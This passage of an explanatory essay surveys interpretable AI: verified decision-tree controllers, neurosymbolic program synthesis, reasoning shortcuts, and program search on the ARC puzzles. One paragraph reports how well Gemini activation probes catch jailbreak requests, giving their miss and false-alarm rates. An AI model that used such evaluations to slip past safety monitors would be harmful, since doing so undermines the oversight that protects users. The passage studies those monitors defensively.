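| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree makes a single comparison to decide which way to push the cart. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. The Atari trees also had easier input than the network they copied, since they received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network worked from the screen image.

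Nobody is likely to read all 9,757 nodes, or even 769. But each decision follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and the Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so a reader can explain any one move in Pong with at most 16 comparisons. Understanding the whole strategy is much harder.

### What the solver proved

The toy version of Pong has one ball in a box and a paddle along the bottom edge. The ball must never reach the bottom where the paddle isn't. Bastani and colleagues could prove this because the tree and the physics are both piecewise linear, meaning that within each region of states, a fixed linear formula gives the next state. They unrolled 40 time steps into one formula made of sums and comparisons. Z3, an automatic solver, then searched for a starting point in the top half of the box from which the ball would not return to the top half within those steps. If there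 is none, the ball always returns, the same argument applies again from there, and the controller never loses. The proof assumes that the ball has a minimum vertical speed.

The tree had played perfectly in testing, but Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball started near the side of the box and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case, found a region where the tree made a clearly poor move, and added one node at the top that takes a safer action there. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. Z3 proved that the controller never loses after either repair, and each check took less than five seconds. The original neural network did not fail from that starting point, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from another.

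The other proofs are weaker. For cart-pole, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics and starting points close to upright. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove *stability*, meaning that the system settles back to its balance point. The proof failed because the tree, though it had only three nodes and was easy to read, was not stable, and neither was the network it copied. The reward only required that the pole not fall, so both got perfect scores without learning to settle.

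Copying a different teacher, a classical control method with stability guarantees, produced a stable controller. The new tree also has three nodes, but each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed action. The stability proof covers starting points where all four numbers describing the cart and pole are within 0.03 of zero, and it uses a close approximation of the physics.

There was no mathematical model of Atari Pong, so nobody could prove that the tree wins. Bastani and colleagues instead measured how far the numbers describing a state could shift without changing the chosen move. For the tree, this took under three seconds at each of five random states. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on a comparable network at four of the states and reached its one-hour limit at the fifth without finishing.

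So a tree can be far easier to verify than a network that plays equally well, even when the tree is too large to read comfortably. The larger obstacle in these examples was the lack of an exact model of the controller's environment. A physical robot would have the same problem, whether its controller was a tree or a network.

### Searching for controllers as programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) allows policies written in a richer domain-specific language than decision trees, which can only compare and branch. Its method also trains a neural network first, then makes small changes to a program, looking for one that behaves as much like the network as possible. In a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs drove more smoothly than the networks and transferred better to tracks they had not trained on. But Bastani and colleagues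 note that neural networks outperform programs of this kind even on cart-pole. *MoËT* (2019) extends VIPER by splitting the work among several decision trees and combining them with a gating function.

Other researchers have tried to search programs so that small steps in the search have small effects. They train a neural network to turn each program into a list of numbers, which is a point in a *latent space* where nearby points should stand for programs that behave alike. The search moves through this space and translates each point back into a program.

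Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) found in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that searching directly over programs works significantly better than searching a learned latent space. Their search changes part of a program and keeps the new version if it scores higher, so it doesn't require training a neural network first. Searches in the latent space were more likely to get stuck at a program that no small step could improve. The learned space seems unnecessary, at least for short programs in a small language.

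### What extra complexity buys

VIPER needed a tree of 127 nodes to score 20 out of 21 at Pong, and one about six times as large, with 769 nodes, to score 21. Whether the last point justifies the larger tree depends on the use; for a controller that must never fail, it might be the only point that matters.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) wanted simple programs for a different reason. They used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors, so that they could learn from the code how the players differ. The human data came from 411 people, who each played up to 300 rounds against simple bots. Four language models played under matching conditions.

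Each candidate program receives the result of the latest round and predicts the player's next move. It contains up to ten adjustable numbers, which gradient descent fits to the data. AlphaEvolve had two goals: accurate predictions and low *Halstead effort*, a standard estimate of how hard code is to understand. For a program with N₁ operators and N₂ operands (the values the operators work on), of which n₁ and n₂ are distinct, the formula is

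effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂).

The expression a + b has one operator and two operands, and its effort is about 2.4. The expression a + b + a × b has a little over twice as many symbols, but its effort is 28, nearly twelve times as much. Effort, like a count of nodes, is only a stand-in for readability.

Many of the evolved programs predicted about equally well but differed in complexity. Wang and colleagues therefore studied the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. The score is roughly the probability that a program gave to the move the player made, so random guessing scores 0.333. The program they chose for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491.

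The most accurate programs also matched a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, on the human data and on one language model, and beat it on the other three. Wang and colleagues think the neural network was more prone to overfitting. The readable programs were no less accurate here, but the task was predicting moves in a small game, so we can't infer much about harder tasks.

The chosen programs all keep a table of how well each move has worked and track the opponent's habits. The program for human players tracks only how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for the two Gemini models track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 looks two moves back. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three stronger models win more often than people because they form a more detailed picture of the opponent.

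They call the programs hypotheses about the players rather than descriptions of what goes on inside them. This caution is warranted because each of the programs for the three stronger models predicts the other two models' moves almost as well as its own model's, even though one program looks further back than the others. A readable program may therefore be only one of several that fit the data.

A comparison from Google shows how one overall score can hide the benefits of added complexity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers read the language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request. One design from early in the run scores every token in several ways, keeps the highest score of each kind, and takes a weighted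 sum. The final design adds learned gates, keeps the lowest scores as well as the highest, and uses two extra penalties in training.

The later design cut the weighted test error from 2.87% to 2.53%. On a collection of unrelated tasks, such as recognising news about technology, the two designs were practically tied at 0.9830 and 0.9833, where 1 is perfect. But on known jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, the early design missed 42% and the later one 11%. False alarms on harmless conversations about security rose from 1.6% with the early design to 6.6% with the later one. Kramár and colleagues report large error bars for many of their results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

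Simpler code doesn't make the classifier readable in this case either, because the code describes the layout of a small neural network and training still sets the weights. The comments also became less helpful over the run. Those in late programs mentioned "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", probably because one of the prompts had asked for a crazy idea.

### Do readers catch the mistakes?

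The rock-paper-scissors programs are short enough to check against their discoverers' descriptions. The human program has about 55 lines. Wang and colleagues report that it includes "stickiness", a bias towards repeating one's last move. In the code, the bias applies to `last_agent_choice_one_hot`. The program has a separate variable for the move in the round just played, so the bias favours the move before that, which is two rounds before the one being predicted. Gradient descent may also make the bias negative, in which case the program would avoid that move. The code alone doesn't show whether this happens, because it doesn't include the fitted numbers.

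The same human program counts a round as a win if the payoff is exactly 0.3, a loss if it is exactly −0.1, and a tie otherwise. If payoffs were ten times as large, it would count every round as a tie. This is easy to see in the code once one thinks to look for it. Wang and colleagues did test robustness with payoffs ten times as large, but they used the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score fell only from 0.491 to 0.462, so the test didn't reveal the flaw in the human program.

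In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps people notice its mistakes. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula that multiplied either two or eight features of an apartment by fixed numbers and added up the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people saw.

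Those who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output for a new apartment, and so, by the definition used here, best at inspecting the model. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely. And when the model made a large mistake, as with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the mistake than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this was due to information overload, and that participants who were busy with the formula may have given less attention to the apartment's unusual features.

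The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, whereas an engineer reviewing a scheduling rule has more training and time. The engineer also judges the rule as a whole before it runs, rather than correcting its answers one at a time. But the apartment experiments show that working out a formula's answer is a separate ability from noticing that the answer is absurd, since people could do the first without doing the second.

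## Neurosymbolic programs: readable logic on top of neural perception

The decision tree that played Atari Pong received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers. A car or robot receives camera input, and nobody knows how to write short symbolic code that finds a pedestrian in an image. A neurosymbolic program can use a neural network for this step and symbolic code for everything after it. If the network reliably turns pixels into symbols with known meanings, people can follow the rest by reading the code.

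To build such a program, someone first designs a domain-specific language. A symbolic search then chooses the program's structure, and gradient descent sets its numerical parameters, including the weights of any neural networks inside it.

### From mouse tracks to a program

Chaudhuri explains the method through NEAR, the system that found the short program for recognising when two mice are sniffing. In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) describe how NEAR found it. They started with recordings of pairs of mice in which experts had labelled the behaviour in every frame. Each frame was a list of 19 numbers. Four gave the positions of the mice, and the rest were derived from those, such as speeds and the distance between the animals. The training data had 12,404 stretches of 100 frames each.

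The language has arithmetic, if-then-else and operations that go through a sequence frame by frame. It also has a small library of functions that pick out certain measurements, such as distances or accelerations, multiply them by weights and add a constant. NEAR begins with an empty program and fills it in by the rules of the grammar:

```
for each frame: ?
for each frame: if ? then ? else ?
for each frame: if Distance > 0 then ? else ?
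```

NEAR scores an unfinished program by putting a neural network in each gap and training the result by gradient descent. A large enough network can imitate any code that could fill the gap, so the trained program's error is an optimistic estimate of the finished program's error. Suppose NEAR has found a complete program with a structural cost of 0.20 and an error of 0.13, for a total of 0.33. If an unfinished program has a structural cost of 0.25 and an error of 0.11 with networks in its gaps, no completion is likely to bring its total below 0.36, so NEAR can drop it. Shah and colleagues prove that the search ends close to the best possible program, provided that the networks imitate code well and training finds nearly the best weights.

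The networks only guide the search, and the finished program contains none:

```
if 0.0217 × distance − 0.2785 > 0
then weighted accelerations + 3.7426
else 1.822 − 0.2143 × distance
```

But the "if" is not an ordinary one. An abrupt switch would hinder gradient descent, so the language defines "if" as a blend of both branches:

result = w × (then) + (1 − w) × (else), where w = σ(β × test).

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the switch is. For two mice 10 units apart that are hardly accelerating, the test gives −0.06, the "then" branch about 3.74 and the "else" branch −0.32. An ordinary "if" would return −0.32, which means no sniff if positive scores count as yes. But with β = 1, w is 0.48 and the blend is about 1.65, a clear yes. So our earlier reading, that pairs between 8.5 and 12.8 units apart always get a no, holds only if the switch is sharp.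 The printed program doesn't include β, so even a careful reader of these three lines could predict the wrong answer.

NEAR also found a program that identifies which basketball player has the ball, with an accuracy of 0.905 compared with 0.945 for a neural network. Shah and colleagues interpret it as computing the distance between the players and the ball. But the code adds a weighted player position to a weighted ball position, which gives a difference only if the learned weights have opposite signs, and the program's structure alone doesn't show whether they do.

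### Libraries of functions

A program is easier to read when its language has functions suited to the task. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), the system that built a library of vector operations, adds such functions to its own language by repeating three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks. Then it turns code that recurs in the solutions into library functions. Finally, it trains a neural network to guide the next search, using both the solved tasks and new ones made by running random programs built from the library.

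For the second step, Chaudhuri gives the example of two programs that edit text:

```
for each character x: if x = '.' then '-' else x
for each character x: if x = '-' then ',' else x
```

They differ only in two characters, so DreamCoder can replace both with calls to one function that takes those characters as inputs. It chooses functions that minimise the combined length of the library and all the solutions written with it, so a function has to save more space in the solutions than it takes up in the library.

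Using its learned library, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a program for sorting a list of numbers that has only five function calls. Written in the original language, the same program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. They say the short version reads naturally as "get the nth largest number" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and they call the library's layers naturally interpretable.

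However, the five calls are clear only to someone who knows what the library functions do. The function that finds the nth largest number is four layers deep and calls others to take a maximum and filter a list. A reader who learns these functions once can understand their use in every program that calls them, which saves effort across a large set of tasks but not for a single program.

DreamCoder's functions also have no meaningful names. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) say in *LILO* that DreamCoder's libraries are not necessarily interpretable and take expertise to decipher. Their system, LILO, uses a language model alongside the symbolic search and extracts shared functions with a faster compression program called Stitch. A language model then names and describes each function from examples of its use. On text-editing tasks, Stitch extracted a pattern that matches a, e, i, o or u and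 called it `fn_42`. The language model renamed it `vowel_regex`, and later functions for handling consonants could refer to it by that name.

Grand and colleagues tested whether the names help a language model write programs. On the text-editing tasks, a model without a library solved 76% of the test problems on average. It solved only 53% with the unnamed functions and 63% when they had names and descriptions. So compression made programs shorter but harder for the model to write, and adding names and descriptions only partly offset this. LILO matched the model without a library, at 77%, only when it also searched by enumeration. On drawing tasks, the names made no difference.

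This is indirect evidence about readability, since nobody tested human readers. The language models dated from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably write better descriptions. Some of LILO's descriptions were wrong. One said that a drawing function doubled a length that stayed the same. Others described loops of moving and turning without mentioning that the result was a polygon. A reader who suspects a mistake in a description can check it against the code, but can't check the name of a neural network's output this way.

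### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Suppose a neural network looks at pictures of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and decides which digit each picture shows. These intermediate symbols are called *concepts*. A program then takes the XOR of two of them. The training data gives the correct XOR for each pair of pictures but doesn't say which digits they show. Now suppose the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

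| Digits in the pictures | Correct XOR | Network's reading | Program's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network is wrong about every picture, but the output is always right because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they agree. The training error is zero, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. Hidden tests with new pairs of pictures wouldn't reveal the mistakes either. The program is easy to read, and we could prove that it computes XOR by trying all four inputs, but the mistakes are in the network.

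Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a system on this task 20 times. It learned to give the right answers every time, but in 11 of the runs it had the digits swapped, about as often as expected from a coin toss.

The swapped networks were also highly confident. Ideally, when both readings give the right answers, a network would give each a probability of one half. Most neurosymbolic systems can't express this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent. If each digit independently has a 50% chance of being 1, all four combinations have a probability of 25%, so the XOR is 1 only half the time. To get the answers right, the network has to be confident in one reading. Van Krieken and colleagues avoided this with a network that assigns probabilities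 to pairs of digits. When the digits differed, it learned to give 50% each to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which at least shows a reader that the concepts are uncertain.

### How common are shortcuts?

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured shortcuts in three kinds of neurosymbolic system. The tasks were computing the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits, and the training data covered every combination. The researchers kept training new models until they had 30 that predicted the answers almost perfectly. All of the models learned a shortcut on parity, and 83%, 97% and 100% of them did on addition, depending on the kind of system.

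Because these networks could process all the inputs at once, they could replace each combination of bits with any combination that has the same parity. Three bits have eight combinations, four with each parity, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to get every answer right, and only one of them also gets the concepts right.

When Marconato and colleagues made the networks read each bit or digit separately, the shortcut rate fell to zero on both tasks. One way to do this is to use the same network for every position. A network that inverts all three bits then gets the parity wrong, so its output doesn't match the training answers. With two bits, the inversions cancel, which is why van Krieken and colleagues still found shortcuts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that addition avoids shortcuts in this setting because adding a digit to itself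 gives a sum that identifies the digit. For example, only 7 added to itself makes 14. The XOR of two equal bits is always 0, so it doesn't identify them.

Even that protection fails if the training data leaves gaps. In another addition task, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, with both digits even or both odd. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which count both false alarms and misses.)

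On real driving scenes, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind them, such as whether the road is clear. A network trained directly on the concepts reached only 60.3 on them, so shortcuts don't explain the whole gap. But the 21-point difference between the two concept scores suggests that the system had found ways to choose actions without getting the concepts right.

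For example, under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a network that reports pedestrians as red lights always gives the right action, but its explanation is false when it stops for a pedestrian. If someone reused the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians it mistook for red lights. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) makes the more general point that such errors surface only when later tasks reuse the concepts.

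### Labels and extra tasks

One labelled picture is enough to distinguish between the two readings of the XOR task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies this idea to addition, using one labelled picture of each digit.

Labels don't always work as well in training. On the addition task with 16 pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels alone raised one system's score on the digits from 0.2 to 21.5 and left the other two near zero. When they also penalised the networks for using some digits much more than others, the three systems scored 41.5, 88.0 and 98.6. On the driving data, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

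Another option is to train the same network on several tasks. If the XOR network also has to supply the inputs for AND, the swapped reading fails because it turns two ones into two zeros, and the program returns 0 instead of 1. Marconato and colleagues tried this with sums and products of handwritten digits. Networks trained only on sums scored zero on the digits, and those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78. When the networks learned both tasks together, all three systems scored at least 98. This makes sense, since the sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, apart from their order. Finding a suitable second task outside arithmetic is difficult.

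Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. Say a network sorts pictures into four groups, A to D, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are 24 ways to assign these digits to the groups. The rule A + D = 3 leaves eight, adding A + B = 1 leaves two, and adding A + C = 2 leaves only the right one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a solver to list all the assignments that satisfy the rules, and adds rules to remove the wrong ones. This is a useful check of the symbolic part, but it assumes that the network sorts the pictures consistently. Preventing shortcuts without a lot of labelling is still an open problem, according to the overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues.

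### Asking the user

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SmartLabel, a system that reduces labeling effort by asking only for the most informative labels. It addresses a related problem, in which the neural networks are given and the system tries to find the program a user wants from a few examples. The networks' mistakes can cause it to reject the right program.

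In one of their examples, a user wants a program that counts the entries greater than 5 in a handwritten list. The list reads 3, 0, an unclear 6 or 9, and 7, so the user gives 2 as the answer. If the network mistakes the 0 for an 8, the correct program returns 3 instead of 2, so an ordinary search discards it.

SmartLabel instead keeps a set of likely readings for each digit: {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. It builds these sets by *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled examples to choose sets large enough to contain the true answer with a given probability. The correct program could now return 2 or 3, so it remains a candidate. Some wrong programs also remain, including one that counts entries below 4 and one that counts entries between 6 and 9, exclusive.

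To choose among them, SmartLabel asks the user either what a digit is or what the program should return on another input. It picks the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most programs. Asking about the third digit might eliminate none, because all the candidates could still return 2 if it is a 9, but asking about the second always eliminates at least one. For example, if the user says the second digit is a 0, the program that counts entries between 6 and 9 can return at most 1, so SmartLabel drops it. SmartLabel keeps asking until all the remaining programs behave alike.

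Barnaby and colleagues tested this on 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with pictures of digits. The networks misread something in 30% of the inputs. SmartLabel found the right program in 98% of runs, compared with 65% and 58% for two earlier methods that assumed the networks were right. On average, it started with about 1,500 candidate programs per task and needed 4.9 questions, compared with 94 when questions were chosen at random. In seven of its nine failures, a set of likely readings left out the correct one.

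A computer with all the correct answers stood in for the user in these tests, but real people make mistakes. SmartLabel's guarantee also requires the right program to be among the candidates, and it covers only the inputs the user supplied. Within those limits, a person who can't read code can choose the right program by answering questions about pictures.

However, choosing the right program doesn't make the network better at detecting objects. Another example is a program that crops photos of people holding baseball bats. In one picture, the network misses the bat held by the person in the middle. SmartLabel can still identify the program the user wants, but that program will leave this person out.

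### What one can prove around an opaque network

In the driving example, a computer can try every combination of concepts and prove that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian" or "red light", but people would like to prove that it stops whenever there is a pedestrian. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) warns that shortcuts undermine proofs that depend on the quality of the concepts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels, so developers have to test the step from image to concept on labelled pictures, which gives an error rate for similar pictures. Testing the concepts separately is still worthwhile because it would expose the swapped XOR network almost immediately.

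A stronger proof is possible when the code doesn't rely on the network to detect the danger. Chaudhuri describes programs in which a short symbolic condition decides whether to use a symbolic rule or a neural network. For example, a car might brake if a laser rangefinder detects an obstacle within a certain distance, and otherwise let the network choose the speed. The earlier proof method, which allows for any network output, might then show that the car always brakes in time. If only the network detects pedestrians, the method can't show that the car will brake for them, because it has to allow for the network reporting an empty road when someone is there.

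## The ARC puzzles: can program search match neural networks?

A readable program is little help if it can't do the job and a neural network can. Program search and neural networks have competed most directly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. ARC contests have run almost every year since 2020, so there is an unusually good record of how the two approaches compare.

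### A puzzle and its program

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a computer receives as digits. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

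Here is a made-up puzzle with two pairs, where 0 is the background:

```
Input 1      Output 1     Input 2      Output 2
0 0 0 0 0    3 3          4 0 0 0      5 5
0 3 3 0 0    0 3          0 0 5 5      5 0
0 3 0 0 2    0 3          0 0 0 5
0 3 0 0 0
```

A program of three steps solves it:

```
shape = largest_shape(grid)
small = crop(shape)
return mirror(small)
```

The first step erases everything except the largest shape, the second crops the grid to the rectangle around that shape, and the third flips the result from left to right. None of the steps adds a row or a column, which proves that the program's output is never bigger than its input.

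A program that instead starts with `tallest_shape` would also get both pairs right. The two programs give different outputs on a grid that contains a column of three cells and a square of four. An evaluator with only the two pairs can't distinguish between them, but a reader can at least see which rule each program uses.

### From brute force to language models

The winning program in the 2020 contest used brute-force search. Its author, known as icecuber, wrote 142 elementary grid transformations by hand, and the program tried chains of them until one fitted the examples. There are about 2.9 million chains of three transformations and 407 million of four. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, while no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. By early 2024 the record had risen only to 33%, and most of the improvement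 came from better domain-specific languages.

Language models then made it possible to search over Python instead. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and asked the model to debug the most promising ones. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 43% with this search. Later that year Jeremy Berman evolved programs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the current contest, Sonnet scored 14% on its own and 53.6% with Berman's method.

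Neural networks that predicted answers directly, without producing a program, were improving just as fast. A team called MindsAI reached 55.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's example pairs before the network predicts the answer. Programs and direct prediction tended to solve different puzzles, so several leading teams combined them. Two weeks after Berman's record, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of $200 per puzzle. It was a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

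### Berman swaps Python for English

In 2025 ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and the original puzzles became ARC-AGI-1. The new set leaves out puzzles that brute force could solve, and a typical puzzle combines several rules. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that many of these rules would need "unwieldy, brittle code", so he kept the evolutionary search but used it to evolve plain English instructions instead of code.

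For each puzzle, xAI's Grok-4 wrote 30 instructions. Other copies of Grok-4 followed each instruction on the example inputs, and the instruction's score was the share of examples they got right, with partial credit for correct cells. If no instruction was perfect, Grok-4 revised the best five based on the errors they had produced. If that also failed, it wrote five new instructions that combined the best ones so far. This method scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best had been 25%.

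The switch to English probably accounts for only a small part of the 26-point rise in Berman's ARC-AGI-1 score, because he also moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok-4, a much stronger model. Eric Pang's system is a fairer comparison. It was still evolving Python in September 2025, and it built up a library of reusable functions, much as DreamCoder does. Kellogg (2025) gives Pang's score on ARC-AGI-1 as 77.1%, which is 2.5 points below Berman's. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the English approach was not possible with models weaker than Grok-4.

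Python functions are "deterministic and testable", and Berman gave up that advantage. In English, our three-step program might read "Take the largest shape, cut it out and flip it from left to right." This is easier to read than code, but "largest" could mean the most cells or the greatest height. The definition of `largest_shape` settles this in the Python version, whereas a neural network has to interpret the English each time and may do so differently on different grids.

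The network may also make mistakes when following a clear instruction. Suppose it follows a correct instruction properly on nine grids out of ten. It would then get at least one of three examples wrong 27% of the time, so the search would sometimes reject the right rule. If the instruction did pass, the final answer would still be wrong one time in ten. A wrong instruction might also pass because the network guessed what the author meant. So the text a person inspects is only part of what produces the answer, and the rest is inside Grok-4.

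Berman's observations suggest this is a practical problem. Berman collected more than 100,000 records of reasoning models producing obviously false instructions, and describes models that call a shape symmetrical when it plainly isn't. A Python program can settle this by checking whether `shape` equals `mirror(shape)`. In a later interview with the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Berman said models had become strong enough to reason about the English descriptions and verify them. But this means using one network to evaluate another's output, whereas running a Python function gives the same result every time.

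By the end of 2025 a company called Poetiq had built a solver that has a language model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code and fixes any errors, according to The Decoder. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that with Google's Gemini 3 Pro the solver scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 per puzzle, while the model alone scored 31% at 81 cents. Gemini 3 Pro was newer than Grok-4, so the comparison with the 29.4% Berman got using English isn't fair. Still, Python could evidently handle many more of these rules than Berman had expected.

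### The scores in December 2026

Newer systems have since surpassed all of these results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with open-source systems that run offline. The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

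The newest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of permitted actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with first-time human players. When the games came out in March 2026, the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

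The two setups differ in what a person can read, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains for an earlier version of the model, released in September. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Some are clear, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Between moves, the adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see, and it condenses long histories to save space. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

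The adapted setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even when the model's reasoning effort was set to "none", so much of the benefit may come from keeping a fuller history rather than from the model's hidden reasoning. Either way, people who want the better score have to accept a memory they can't fully inspect.

### Chollet's case and the scaling reply

Chollet argues that a trained neural network handles a new problem by relating it to situations it saw in training. If its weights are fixed and it can't search, it can't build anything new for a problem unlike those. Program synthesis, which searches over programs, can combine a small set of general operations in a new way for each puzzle, and a few examples are enough to test the result. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Chollet proposed using neural networks to guide the search. At the end of 2024, he and his colleagues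 predicted that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis or a closely related kind of search within two years.

Proponents of scaling argue that networks with more training of the right kind will learn to solve unfamiliar problems themselves. Berman came to a similar view. Berman thinks networks learn only what their training covers, but that training can include reasoning, the skill that lets a system acquire other skills.

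The scores since then favour the scaling reply, at least on these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues object that the models may be too familiar with ARC. Their test presents the grids as digits and never mentions colours or ARC, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning refers to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material, though Chollet and colleagues can't say how much this helps. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the scores on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, where the leading score rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, though developers may have trained their models on similar games.

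The success of reasoning models also partly supports Chollet's side, because these models search before they answer. Chollet and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is a "natural language program", and describe test-time training as refining a program made of weights. But if all of these count as programs, we can't tell whether anyone can audit something just from knowing that it is a program. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. Few people would read the longer version. It also works through only one puzzle, while our three-step program runs unchanged on any grid.

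CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, shows that a search for short descriptions can leave a reader with network weights instead of readable code. It starts with a small random network for each puzzle and uses gradient descent to find a short description of the examples, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. With 76,000 weights and no training on other puzzles, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

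### What ARC leaves out

ARC can't settle whether program search could replace neural networks in general, because its puzzles don't include the kinds of tasks that are hardest to program. The input is at most 900 digits, and Chollet designed the puzzles to require neither language nor facts about the world. Finding a shape or mirroring it takes a few lines of code. Nobody knows how to write comparably short code for translating a newspaper article or spotting a pedestrian.

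Such code may not exist for language. Translation requires knowledge of tens of thousands of words and how people use them, and storing that knowledge takes space in any form. A few hundred lines of Python can define and train a small language model, but reading them tells us little about what the model will write, because nearly everything it has learned is in the weights, as with the classifiers that AlphaEvolve designed for Gemini.

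For vision, the search also lacks good building blocks. ARC's designers can list the basic concepts a puzzle may use, and icecuber could turn many of them into functions by hand. But the functions that reliably recognise objects in photographs are neural networks. A program search that uses them produces a neurosymbolic program, which has the problems we have already seen with the meaning of its concepts. A compact program for vision may still be possible, but success on ARC is not evidence that one exists.

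### Being a program and writing one

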